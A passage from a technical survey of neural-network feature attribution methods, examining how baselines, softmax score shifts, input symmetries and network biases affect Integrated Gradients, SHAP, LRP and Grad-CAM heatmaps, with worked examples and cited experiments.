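Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a health model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, IG would give a blood sugar level of zero a score of zero, although that level would be fatal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a linear model in which the score depends on how gender is coded. With a baseline of zeros, being male gets a score of 0 under one coding and −10 when the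 codes are swapped, because zero stands for a man in the first coding and a woman in the second. With the average as the baseline, the score is the same under both codings.

A rule that calculates the baseline from the data can do better than a fixed number, but rules differ in what they survive. Kindermans and colleagues' black image used the smallest value in the whole dataset for every pixel, which is why the checkerboard defeated it. Suppose we take the smallest value of each pixel separately:

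$$b_j = \min_{x \in \text{data}} x_j.$$

Adding $m_j$ to pixel $j$ in every image raises this minimum by $m_j$, so the baseline moves with any shift that is the same for every image, even if the shift varies across pixels. For the original digits, the baseline should still be the black image, provided every pixel is black in at least one picture. Kindermans and colleagues did not test this baseline, but by the algebra above it would have kept both the checkerboard and the cat out of IG's heatmaps.

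| Baseline rule | Same offset for all pixels | Patterned offset | Black and white codes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | changes meaning | changes meaning | changes meaning |
| Smallest value in the dataset | same meaning | changes meaning | changes meaning |
| Smallest value of each pixel | same meaning | same meaning | changes meaning |
| Average of each pixel | same meaning | same meaning | same meaning |

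The average looks best in this table, but even a baseline that passes every test there isn't necessarily the right one. In the two-pixel model, the picture $(0, 1)$ gets the scores $(0, 1)$ against black, $(-2, 0)$ against white, and $(-1, 0.5)$ against a uniform grey of one half. Each set of scores stays the same if its baseline shifts with the data, yet the three sets disagree. The elementwise minimum has its own problems outside images. For loan applicants, it would combine the lowest income, the smallest debt and the youngest age into a person who may not exist, and one faulty record could change it.

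Sometimes the purpose of the explanation narrows the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant's baseline should match her on features she can't change, such as age, so that only the features she can change receive scores. This supports the objection, since the baseline is chosen to fit what she wants to know. They also concede that in some situations no single baseline is compelling, and suggest averaging over several.

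Moving the baseline doesn't help with every recoding either. If a bank stores the logarithm of income, the straight line from baseline to input passes through different incomes, so IG's scores will generally change even when both endpoints represent the same people. Marginal SHAP would not change, because it evaluates the model only at each feature's endpoint values. But Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that coarser changes, such as sorting ages into bins or encoding race in a particular way, can alter how important a feature appears under SHAP, and that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. Binning discards information, so no shift of the background data can undo it.

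### Taking the reference point from covariance

PatternAttribution, which *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) introduced, spares the user the choice. It learns a direction $a$, called a pattern, for each neuron and looks for the reference point along that direction, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes. In Kindermans and colleagues' notation, the reference point is

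$$x_0 = x - a\,(w \cdot x), \qquad \text{with } w \cdot a = 1,$$

which makes the neuron's weighted sum zero at $x_0$. The layer-by-layer rule uses only the step from the reference point to the input, divided by $w \cdot x$. That step is $a\,(w \cdot x)$, so the division leaves just $a$, which for a linear neuron is the same in every encoding.

In the two-pixel model with $a = (0.4, 0.2)$, the reference point for the picture $(0, 1)$ is $(-0.4, 0.8)$. In the encoding from −1 to 0, it is $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which corresponds to $(0.8, 1.4)$ in the original encoding. So the reference point given by this formula, which leaves out the bias, does not shift with the data. The scores are still $(0.8, 0.2)$ in both encodings, because they depend only on the direction of the step.

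For a single linear neuron, PatternAttribution's scores are $w_j a_j$ times the output, so the picture affects them only through the output. A picture with pixel values $(0.5, 0)$ also has an output of 1, and it gets the same scores of $(0.8, 0.2)$ as $(0, 1)$, even though the bright pixel is on the other side. In a deep network the picture also determines which neurons are active, so the heatmaps do vary. But the method avoids the offset problem by relying on how the training data vary together, so its scores do not compare the picture with a black image.

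### Normalizing the data and removing the biases

If the software subtracts the average image, as Kindermans and colleagues suggest, zero represents the average image in every encoding. A zero baseline then becomes an average baseline, even if the user didn't intend it. Using an average baseline was an improvement in Koenen and Wright's simulations. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation also removes the effect of changes in units.

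Whether normalization removes the offset depends on how and where it is done. If the software uses an average computed before the shift, the offset remains. Subtracting a single average can't remove an offset that differs from image to image. A manipulator could also add the cat image after normalization and adjust the biases to compensate, so an auditor would have to check the values that enter the first layer.

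Removing the biases attacks the construction itself, since the offset cancels only because the first-layer biases absorb $w \cdot m$. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained such networks for a different reason, which was to make IG cheap to compute. With ReLU neurons and no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$ too:

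$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x).$$

The slopes are then the same at every point on the line from zero to $x$, so the average slope in the IG formula is the slope at $x$. IG with a zero baseline therefore equals gradient times input, and computing it takes one gradient calculation instead of dozens or hundreds.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. Hesse and colleagues measured how often the correct label was among a network's top five guesses on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This rate fell from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16, and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50. With biases, gradient times input differed from IG by 79% to 98% on average, relative to the size of the scores. Without them, the difference was at most 1.2%, which Hesse and colleagues attributed to the numerical approximation of IG.

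Removing the bias is an odd remedy for the offset, though, because it makes the network's output depend on the shift. In the two-pixel model without a bias, the picture stored as $(-1, 0)$ gets an output of −2 instead of 1, so input invariance no longer requires its scores to stay the same. (A network without a bias could still cancel an offset by changing its weights if some feature had the same non-zero value in every input, since that feature could act as a bias.) Removing the bias also makes the zero baseline easier to justify, because the output there is always exactly zero and the scores add up to the whole prediction. But Hesse and colleagues themselves warn that this baseline still tends to give low scores to features with values close to zero, which can mislead.

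### How much the scores depend on the baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines for IG on Inception V4, an image classifier. For 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they ranked the pixels by score under each baseline, replaced the top-ranked pixels, and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell. Baselines from the training data or from uniform random noise beat most of the others. A blurred copy of the photograph did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. When the test instead removed a box around the centre of the heatmap, all the baselines performed similarly and only slightly better than random scores.

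Blurring does well as a baseline when the test also deletes pixels by blurring them, which suggests the test is circular. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something, so the test needs a baseline too, and it can favour methods that use the same one. Sturmfels and colleagues drew no conclusion about which baseline is best.

More recent results don't resolve whether the choice of baseline removes the offset problem. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG and two variants that follow other paths, each with three baselines, using ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. It scored the saliency maps on the DiffID benchmark, where higher is better.

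| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero image with a blurred copy nearly doubles IG's score, and each method does best with a different baseline. The paper promotes the method in the bottom row, which might be a reason for caution about that method's lead, but the spread in IG's row is hard to dismiss. These scores measure test performance, so they don't measure how many pixels change rank.

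In SHAP, the background data serves as the baseline. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) held one test case fixed in each of four time-series datasets, changed the background set ten times, and measured the similarity of the resulting scores. KernelSHAP, the widely used general-purpose version, was the most sensitive of the six methods compared. One case per dataset is weak evidence for how large the effect usually is. The effect certainly exists, though, because a new background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP is approximating, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out. More sampling can remove random error within one background, but it can't remove the differences between backgrounds.

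According to the review of this work in *FRInGe* (2026), a common response is to average IG over baselines from the training data. These baselines shift with the data when a constant is added to every input, and averaging over them avoids the blindness to one particular colour. The user still has to decide which data to draw from.

### Baselines for language models

A language model receives each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Text has no equivalent of a black image, so people use as the baseline a vector of zeros, the embedding of a padding token (which fills unused positions) or a mask token, or the average of all embeddings.

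An offset affects these baselines differently. Suppose we add a vector $m$ to every embedding in the model's table and subtract it in the next step. The model's output for every text stays the same. The padding and mask embeddings are entries in the table, so they shift by $m$ too, and so does the average embedding. The zero vector does not shift, so its position relative to the word embeddings changes.

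Zero vectors are still used as baselines. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used one with IG to find which words led two Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test instead of real use. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default baseline in the software library Captum. *BiPETE* (2025), a study of models that predict alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, used padding tokens.

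Padding passes the offset test but isn't necessarily a good stand-in for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next word never learn to treat either zeros or padding as an absence of information. The paper's own model was trained to fill in masked words, so its mask embedding does represent missing information. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) offers some indirect support. Replacing dropped words with zero vectors often made gradients explode during training, and using the average embedding instead prevented this. This finding concerns training, not attribution, but it suggests that a zero vector can be a very strange input for a language model.

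*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) chooses among the four options by a different criterion: the model's output at the baseline should be as close to zero as possible, so that the scores add up to the prediction. This makes the sum easy to interpret, but many inputs could have an output near zero without representing a missing word.

Knowledge of the data can produce a better baseline. In *Beyond Attention* (2026), which studies a model of gut bacteria, each token is the sum of an embedding for the species and one for its abundance. An all-zero baseline would erase both. The study keeps the species embedding and replaces the abundance embedding with the one the model learned for zero abundance. The scores are then relative to a sample in which those bacteria are missing, a comparison a biologist can understand.

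### Whether the fault lies in the method or its use

Gradient times input and LRP have the offset problem because the methods themselves fix zero as the baseline. Users can avoid it only by controlling how the input is encoded.

The IG and SHAP calculations are sound, and Kindermans and colleagues go too far in calling the changed heatmaps incorrect attributions, because each heatmap is a correct comparison with some baseline. The mistake is to specify that baseline as stored numbers and then treat the two heatmaps as the same comparison. The axioms don't prevent this mistake. Completeness, for instance, holds for IG with any baseline, so the arguments for IG don't settle which baseline to use, even though that is its most consequential setting.

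Being free to choose the baseline is enough to reproduce the cat without changing the data. In a linear model with no zero weights, the baseline $b_j = x_j - \hat{s}_j / w_j$ produces any chosen scores $\hat{s}$. For the two-pixel picture, the baseline $(-2.5, 1)$ produces the scores $(5, 0)$ that earlier required an offset of $(2.5, -1)$. An auditor should therefore ask to see the baseline converted back into a picture, a text or a patient record. The auditor would immediately see that a pixel value of −2.5 is suspicious, but could learn almost nothing from "all zeros" in a configuration file.

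## Other changes the model ignores: shifted class scores and input symmetries

The plain gradient uses no baseline, and it passes the constant-shift test. But it fails a similar test at the network's output, where a classifier turns its class scores into probabilities.

### Adding the same amount to every class score

A classifier computes one score $f_i(x)$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

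$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

If we add the same number $g$ to every class score, each exponential gains a factor $e^g$, which cancels from the fraction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the number need not be a constant. It can be any function $g(x)$ of the input, as long as every class gets the same amount. The new class scores are $\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)$, and their slopes are

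$$\nabla \tilde f_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x).$$

The probabilities are unchanged at every input, so their gradients are unchanged too. The same is true of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities. But the class-score gradient has changed by $\nabla g$, and since we can choose $g$ freely, we can give that gradient any value.

Take a classifier for cats and dogs with two pixels and the class scores

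$$f_{\text{cat}} = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_{\text{dog}} = x_2.$$

The second pixel adds the same amount to both scores, so it has no effect on the probabilities. If we add $g(x) = 3x_2 - 2x_1$ to both, the scores become $\tilde f_{\text{cat}} = 4x_2$ and $\tilde f_{\text{dog}} = 4x_2 - 2x_1$. For the picture $(1, 1)$, this gives:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for cat and dog | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
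| Probability of cat | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the cat score | (2, 1) | (0, 4) |
| IG for the cat score, zero baseline | (2, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient of the cat probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |
| IG for the cat probability, zero baseline | (0.38, 0) | (0.38, 0) |

In the altered network, the gradient of the cat score gives all the credit to the pixel that doesn't affect the prediction. Even in the original network, it gives that pixel some credit.

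The gradient fails here because the class scores differ, unlike in the constant-shift test. Changing the baseline doesn't help IG, because for any baseline, IG for the altered score equals IG for the old score plus IG for $g$.

This violates implementation invariance only if we count the probabilities, rather than the class score, as the model's output. The two networks are then the same function and must have the same attributions, whereas their class scores are different functions, whose attributions may differ. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) concludes that IG must explain probabilities to remain independent of how the network is built.

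### Why class-score gradients usually look sensible

If class-score gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts from the fact that a class score has two parts:

$$f_i(x) = \log p_i(x) + \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The second part is the same for every class, and it is the only part that $g$ changes. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant, as the joint probability density of the picture $x$ and class $i$. Under this interpretation, the shared part describes how typical the picture is of the data as a whole, and the gradient of the cat score shows which changes would make the picture more typical of cat pictures. Standard classifier training doesn't constrain the shared part, though it may happen to be close to the real distribution of images.

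To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with an extra penalty that pulls the implied density towards the data. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%, but the gradients became more structured and did better as explanations. Making the density fit the data less well had the opposite effect. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that the gradients look good partly for reasons unrelated to how the network tells the classes apart, which is awkward for anyone who uses them to explain classification.

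### A heatmap that always points to the same corner

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) show that someone could exploit the part shared by all class scores. They used Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes a coarse heatmap from a late convolutional layer by weighting the layer's feature maps with the gradient of a class score. They altered a pretrained image classifier, VGG19, by adding the same amount to every class score, based on the network's activity in one corner of the picture.

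The altered network gave the same probabilities as before. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for those probabilities did not change either, but its heatmaps for class scores now highlighted that corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Lerma and Lucas show only a few pictures, but the result for probabilities follows from the algebra, so it holds for every picture.

Unlike the cat in the constant-shift experiment, this manipulation doesn't change the data, so inspecting the stored images would not reveal it. Further training would not remove it either, because the loss doesn't depend on the added amount and the gradient through the new connection is therefore zero. An auditor with the original network could still notice that the raw class scores had changed.

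### Explaining the class score or the probability

The chain rule shows how the two choices are related. The slope of the probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_j} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_j} \right).$$

Every term compares class $c$ with a rival, so anything the classes share cancels. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for Grad-CAM's heatmaps before the final step, which discards negative values. It gives the example of a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The heatmap for the cat's class score also highlights the boxer, but the heatmap for the cat's probability does not.

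The main argument for class scores is that the slopes of a probability are nearly zero when the network is very confident. For the picture $(10, 1)$ in the example, the cat score exceeds the dog score by 20, and the slope of the cat probability in $x_1$ is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but for this reason they accept that Grad-CAM may do better with class scores. IG is less affected because it averages slopes along the whole line.

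They suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option, although in their preliminary tests its heatmaps rarely differed noticeably from those for the probability. Taking the logarithm removes the factor $p_c$, but the remaining weights $p_k$ add up to $1 - p_c$, so the slopes still vanish when the network is confident.

The log odds, $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$, avoid both problems. They depend only on the probabilities, so $g$ cancels. In the two-class example they equal $f_{\text{cat}} - f_{\text{dog}} = 2x_1$, which has a slope of 2 in $x_1$ however confident the network is. So saturation is a weak reason to explain a single class score, at least when the user wants to know why the network chose one class over the others.

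### Explanations that stay put and explanations that move

The changes so far have altered numbers without moving any features. Many models also ignore changes that move the features, such as shifting a picture sideways. The attribution scores should then move too, because a heatmap that stayed in place when the object moved would be wrong.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, make this precise for models that ignore a whole group $G$ of transformations. A group here is a set of reversible changes that includes every combination of its members, such as all the shifts of a signal that wraps around at the ends. If $\tau$ is one of the transformations, the model satisfies $f(\tau x) = f(x)$. An explanation $e$ is *invariant* if it stays the same and *equivariant* if it moves with the input:

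$$e(\tau x) = e(x) \quad \text{or} \quad e(\tau x) = \tau\, e(x).$$

Their example is a network that detects abnormal heartbeats in an electrocardiogram. If the recording starts a little later, the score for each time point should move with the heartbeat, so a feature attribution should be equivariant. A list of the training examples that most influenced the prediction should be invariant, because it does not refer to positions in the recording.

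They measure both properties by comparing explanations before and after each transformation and averaging over the group:

$$\text{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\tau \in G} s\big[e(\tau x),\, e(x)\big], \qquad \text{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\tau \in G} s\big[e(\tau x),\, \tau\, e(x)\big].$$

For numerical scores, $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple of the other. A method can therefore get a perfect mark even if all its scores double. For very large groups, such as all orderings of 1,000 points, the average is over 50 random transformations rather than the whole group.

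### Which methods follow the symmetry

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the gradient is equivariant if the transformation preserves lengths and angles, as rotations, reflections and reorderings of the features do. Stretching a feature breaks this equivariance.

Their conditions for IG and gradient times input are stricter. Each transformation in the group must only reorder the features, because these methods multiply each feature's slope by its distance from the baseline, and mixing features does not preserve those products. Each transformation must also leave the baseline unchanged. The same two conditions are enough for methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value and record the change in output.

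The product model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has the same output when its two features swap places, but whether IG's scores swap with them depends on the baseline. With baseline $(1, 1)$, IG gives the input $(2, 3)$ the scores $(2, 3)$ and the input $(3, 2)$ the scores $(3, 2)$, so the scores swap correctly. With baseline $(1, 0)$, which changes when the features swap, IG gives $(1.5, 4.5)$ for the first input and $(2, 4)$ for the second. An equivariant method would give $(4.5, 1.5)$ for the second, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(2, 4)$. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for the unswapped input gives an equivariance of 0.85.

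| Explanation | Should be | Guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | equivariant | the transformation preserves lengths and angles |
| IG, gradient times input, replacing single features | equivariant | the transformation only reorders features and the baseline is invariant |
| Influential training examples, found from the loss | invariant | always |
| Influential training examples or human concepts, found from a hidden layer | invariant | the layer is invariant |

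The baseline condition and the constant-shift test favour different baselines. A baseline of zeros failed under offsets but meets the condition, because reordering its pixels leaves it unchanged. The average training image did well under offsets, but it is usually brighter where objects tend to be, so translating it gives a different image. A baseline filled with a single average colour meets the condition and works under a uniform offset, but fails when the offset is a checkerboard pattern.

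### Averaging over the transformations

Any explanation can be made invariant by averaging it over the group:

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\tau \in G} e(\tau x).$$

The average is invariant because transforming $x$ first only changes the order of the explanations in the sum. For methods that detect human concepts in a network's hidden layers, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that invariance rose steadily as they averaged over more transformations and became perfect once they used the whole group. They still prefer methods that are invariant by design, and they warn against treating the averaged version as a repaired original, since it explains a whole class of equivalent inputs at once.

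For a feature attribution this average is the wrong one. In the product model with baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives $(1.75, 4.25)$ for both $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 2)$, so the second feature gets most of the credit whichever value it has. To obtain equivariance, we have to undo each transformation before averaging:

$$e_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\tau \in G} \tau^{-1} e(\tau x).$$

This gives $(2.75, 3.25)$ for the first input and $(3.25, 2.75)$ for the second. Averaging IG over the baselines $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives the same scores, so in this case the procedure is equivalent to replacing an asymmetric baseline with a symmetric pair.

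### Experiments on models with known symmetries

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested 12 methods, including six feature attributions, on models from the literature that suit each kind of data.

| Data | Model | Transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | convolutional network | shifts in time |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | graph neural network | reordering the atoms |
| ModelNet40 (3D objects) | Deep Set | reordering the points |
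| IMDb (film reviews) | bag-of-words network | reordering the words |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | convolutional network | shifts of the picture |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 (photographs) | WideResNet | rotations and reflections |

The models are exactly invariant in every row but the last. The tests used between 433 and 1,000 cases per dataset and a baseline of zeros wherever a method needed one. The results agreed with the proofs. Two methods that draw random baselines, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, consistently failed. The paper shows five pictures of clothing on which Gradient Shap failed, with cosine similarities between 0.06 and 0.21, although the prediction barely changed. Some of this may be sampling noise, because a method that uses random numbers can give different heatmaps for the same picture.

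The WideResNets are only approximately invariant, and the feature attributions did much worse on them. When Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied the STL10 network to CINIC-10, another collection of photographs, the average equivariance was 0.87 for IG, 0.85 for DeepLIFT (which traces the output's difference from a baseline back through the layers) and 0.81 for Gradient Shap. During training, the network's predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. The same happened with convolutional networks that had learned to ignore shifts by training on shifted examples instead of having the invariance built in.

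Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. So when a model is only approximately invariant, a changed heatmap does not prove that the method is at fault, because the heatmap may correctly reflect a change in the slopes.

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains the model to have equivariant attributions, because correcting the explanation afterwards leaves a model that still relies on different evidence when the picture moves. This seems the better remedy if the fault is in the model. However, equivariance can then no longer serve as an independent check, because the model has been optimized for it.

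### Tests on transformers

Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process them as a sequence. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) rotated pictures by 5 degrees and shifted them by 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically. On DeiT-III, a transformer with patches 16 pixels wide, two attribution methods designed for transformers, AttnLRP and LeGrad, highlighted different features after these changes. Neither shift is a whole number of patches, so the network receives patches with different contents, not the same patches in new places. This may be why small shifts change the attributions even when the prediction hardly changes.

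The paper's own method, DAVE, applies many small shifts and rotations to the input, undoes each one on the resulting map and averages the maps. This is similar to $e_{\text{eq}}$ above, but limited to small transformations. DAVE also leaves out the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the attention weights and other internal factors. Its maps were steadier in the pictures shown, but averaging over small shifts gives a method an obvious advantage in a test that uses small shifts. DAVE's last step multiplies by the pixel values, so an offset that the first layer cancels would still change its maps, by the same algebra as in the constant-shift test.

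*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to local windows. The method divides these networks into four kinds of operation and gives each a rule that preserves the total score. Operations that only rearrange patches pass the scores through exactly, which fits the role of reordering in Crabbé and van der Schaar's proofs. Nishankar and colleagues prove that the method is equivariant under certain conditions. They also find that simpler extensions of LRP can produce maps that locate the object well even though their scores add up to zero or to several times the right total.

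However, the total that HiLRP preserves is a class score. In the cat-and-dog example, adding $g$ raised this score from 3 to 4 without changing any probability. A map can therefore add up exactly to the class score and still include an arbitrary amount unrelated to the prediction.

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji compared methods more broadly, testing seven on convolutional networks and transformers with five image datasets. They flipped, rotated, shifted or recoloured images and, whenever the predicted class stayed the same, compared the heatmaps after undoing any flip, rotation or shift. A method that always drew the same heatmap would do well on colour changes, so a second measure rewards heatmaps that change when the prediction does. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

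Grad-CAM came first overall with 64.66%, followed by BlurIG (a variant of IG that starts from a blurred picture) with 63.23% and IG with 61.33%. Daroya and colleagues report that all seven methods did better, on average, on transformers than on convolutional networks. Much of that lead comes from the weak results of one older convolutional network, ResNet50. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, beat both transformers on all five datasets with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The test requires only that the predicted class stay the same, so the probabilities may have changed, and some change in the heatmap may be justified.

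With text, it is harder to say what should stay the same. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) applied SHAP to the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT before and after paraphrasing film reviews. Its index of explanation stability fell slightly in all 12 comparisons, for example from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT on one test set. The index varied much more between models, with values below 0.02 for DistilBERT and up to 0.22 for RoBERTa.

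A paraphrase replaces words instead of rearranging them, so neither invariance nor equivariance has an exact meaning for it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues that the ranking of words may rightly change when a paraphrase changes how the words depend on one another, and its method gives up some stability for this reason. An unstable ranking therefore counts against an attribution method only if the model used both wordings in the same way, which an unchanged prediction does not establish.

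## The conflict between adding up to the output and depending only on the weights

The constant-shift test works because a network's biases can absorb an offset. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, trace a more general problem to the biases. Near any input, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant. They argue that feature scores can't both account for the output and depend only on that local function, because there is no score for the constant.

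### One linear function per region

Once we know which ReLU neurons are active, meaning that their output isn't zero, the rest of the calculation only multiplies by weights and adds biases. The inputs that activate the same neurons form a region, and throughout that region

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

The vector $w$ is the gradient, and $b$ is the combined effect of all the biases that reach the output. The network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the earlier example of an output that rises and then stays flat, has $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ below $x = 1$, and $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ above it.

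An attribution has *weak dependence* if, within each region, the scores depend only on $w$ and $b$, not on where $x$ lies. The idea comes from linear models, where people often display the weights, which are the same for every input. The gradient has weak dependence because it equals $w$, but gradient times input does not because it multiplies $w$ by $x$.

Weak dependence conflicts with completeness as defined at the start, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline. If the scores are constant within a region, so is their sum, but the output varies. For $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, the same two scores would have to add up to 1 at $(0, 1)$ and 3 at $(1, 1)$.

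Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition of completeness, which we can call recoverability. It requires a function $\phi$ that calculates the output from the scores $S(x)$ and the input:

$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and } x.$$

The same $\phi$ has to work for every network, since otherwise it could ignore the scores and run the network. The gradient of $2x_1 + x_2$ is $(2, 1)$, which adds up to 3 at every input. But multiplying it by the input $(0, 1)$ and summing gives the correct output of 1, so for this model the gradient is recoverable even though it fails the sum rule. In a second version of the definition, $\phi$ receives the scores at the input and at a baseline and has to return the difference between the two outputs. The sum rule is a special case where $\phi$ adds up the scores at the input.

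### The proof and its missing condition

Suppose that an attribution has both weak dependence and recoverability. Within a region, weak dependence makes the scores a function of $w$ and $b$. Together these are $d + 1$ numbers, while there are only $d$ scores. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that two different pairs, $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$, must produce the same scores. Since $\phi$ then receives the same information for both networks at every $x$ in the region, it must return the same output:

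$$w \cdot x + b = w' \cdot x + b'.$$

Two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and the same constant, which contradicts the assumption that the pairs differ.

The counting step is not valid as it stands, because one real number can encode two. Suppose a model has one feature, with $w = 0.25$ and $b = 0.71$. Interleaving the digits gives the single score 0.2751. A function $\phi$ can separate the digits and calculate $0.25x + 0.71$ for any $x$. With a fixed convention for numbers that have two decimal expansions, this works for every $w$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. To cover all real values, we can first map them one-to-one into that range. The score depends only on $w$ and $b$, and the output is recoverable, so both definitions hold.

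Requiring the scores to vary continuously with $w$ and $b$ rules this out, because the digit code changes several digits at once on a tiny increase from 0.1999… to 0.2. The requirement also repairs the argument. For one feature, choose a circle of $(w, b)$ pairs and compare each pair's score with that of the opposite pair. Moving both pairs halfway around the circle swaps them, so the difference between their scores changes sign. By continuity, the difference is zero somewhere along the way, and there the two opposite pairs have the same score. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to any number of features, because every continuous map from a sphere in $d + 1$ dimensions to lists of $d$ numbers gives some two opposite points the same list. The paper doesn't state a continuity condition in its definitions or proof. This gap does little practical harm, since nobody would want scores that encode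 a second number in alternate digits.

With a baseline $x_0$, there is no conflict if the input $x$ and the baseline lie in the same region. The constant $b$ then cancels from the difference in output, which is $w \cdot (x - x_0)$, so the gradient is enough. The conflict remains when the two points lie in different regions with different constants.

The theorem matters less to a user who already has the prediction, because the gradient gives $w$, and $b$ is then $f(x) - w \cdot x$. The theorem rules out fitting both the local weights and the output into a list with one number per feature.

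### Rankings that change within a region

Srinivas and Fleuret use IG to show what can go wrong without weak dependence. Their function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and zero otherwise. With baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives these scores:

| Input | Output | IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) |

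All three inputs lie in the region where the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, yet the ranking reverses. This happens because IG also counts the slopes on the first part of the line from the baseline, where $x_2$ has the larger weight, and that part makes up more of the line when the input is closer to the baseline. Multiplying by the input does not cause the reversal, since the two features have equal values in every row.

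This function jumps at the edges of its regions, which the output of a ReLU network can't do. But the continuous function

$$x_1 + x_2 + 2\max(x_1, 1) + 2\min(x_2, 1) - 2$$

agrees with it when both features are at most 1 or both are above 1, and IG gives it the same scores. A small ReLU network can compute it, so the reversal doesn't depend on the jumps. The function is also a sum of one-feature functions, so SHAP must give these scores too, as must any other complete method that gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

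### Why networks without biases escape

If a ReLU network has no biases, $b$ is zero in every region, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also notes. Only the $d$ numbers in $w$ remain, and the gradient has room for all of them. To prove that it recovers the output, Srinivas and Fleuret use the scaling property of such networks noted earlier, $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. If we stretch the input by a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$, the output grows by $\varepsilon f(x)$. By the definition of the slope, it also grows by $\varepsilon\, \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. Therefore

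$$f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x.$$

The gradient is constant within each region and recovers the output, so the two properties no longer conflict.

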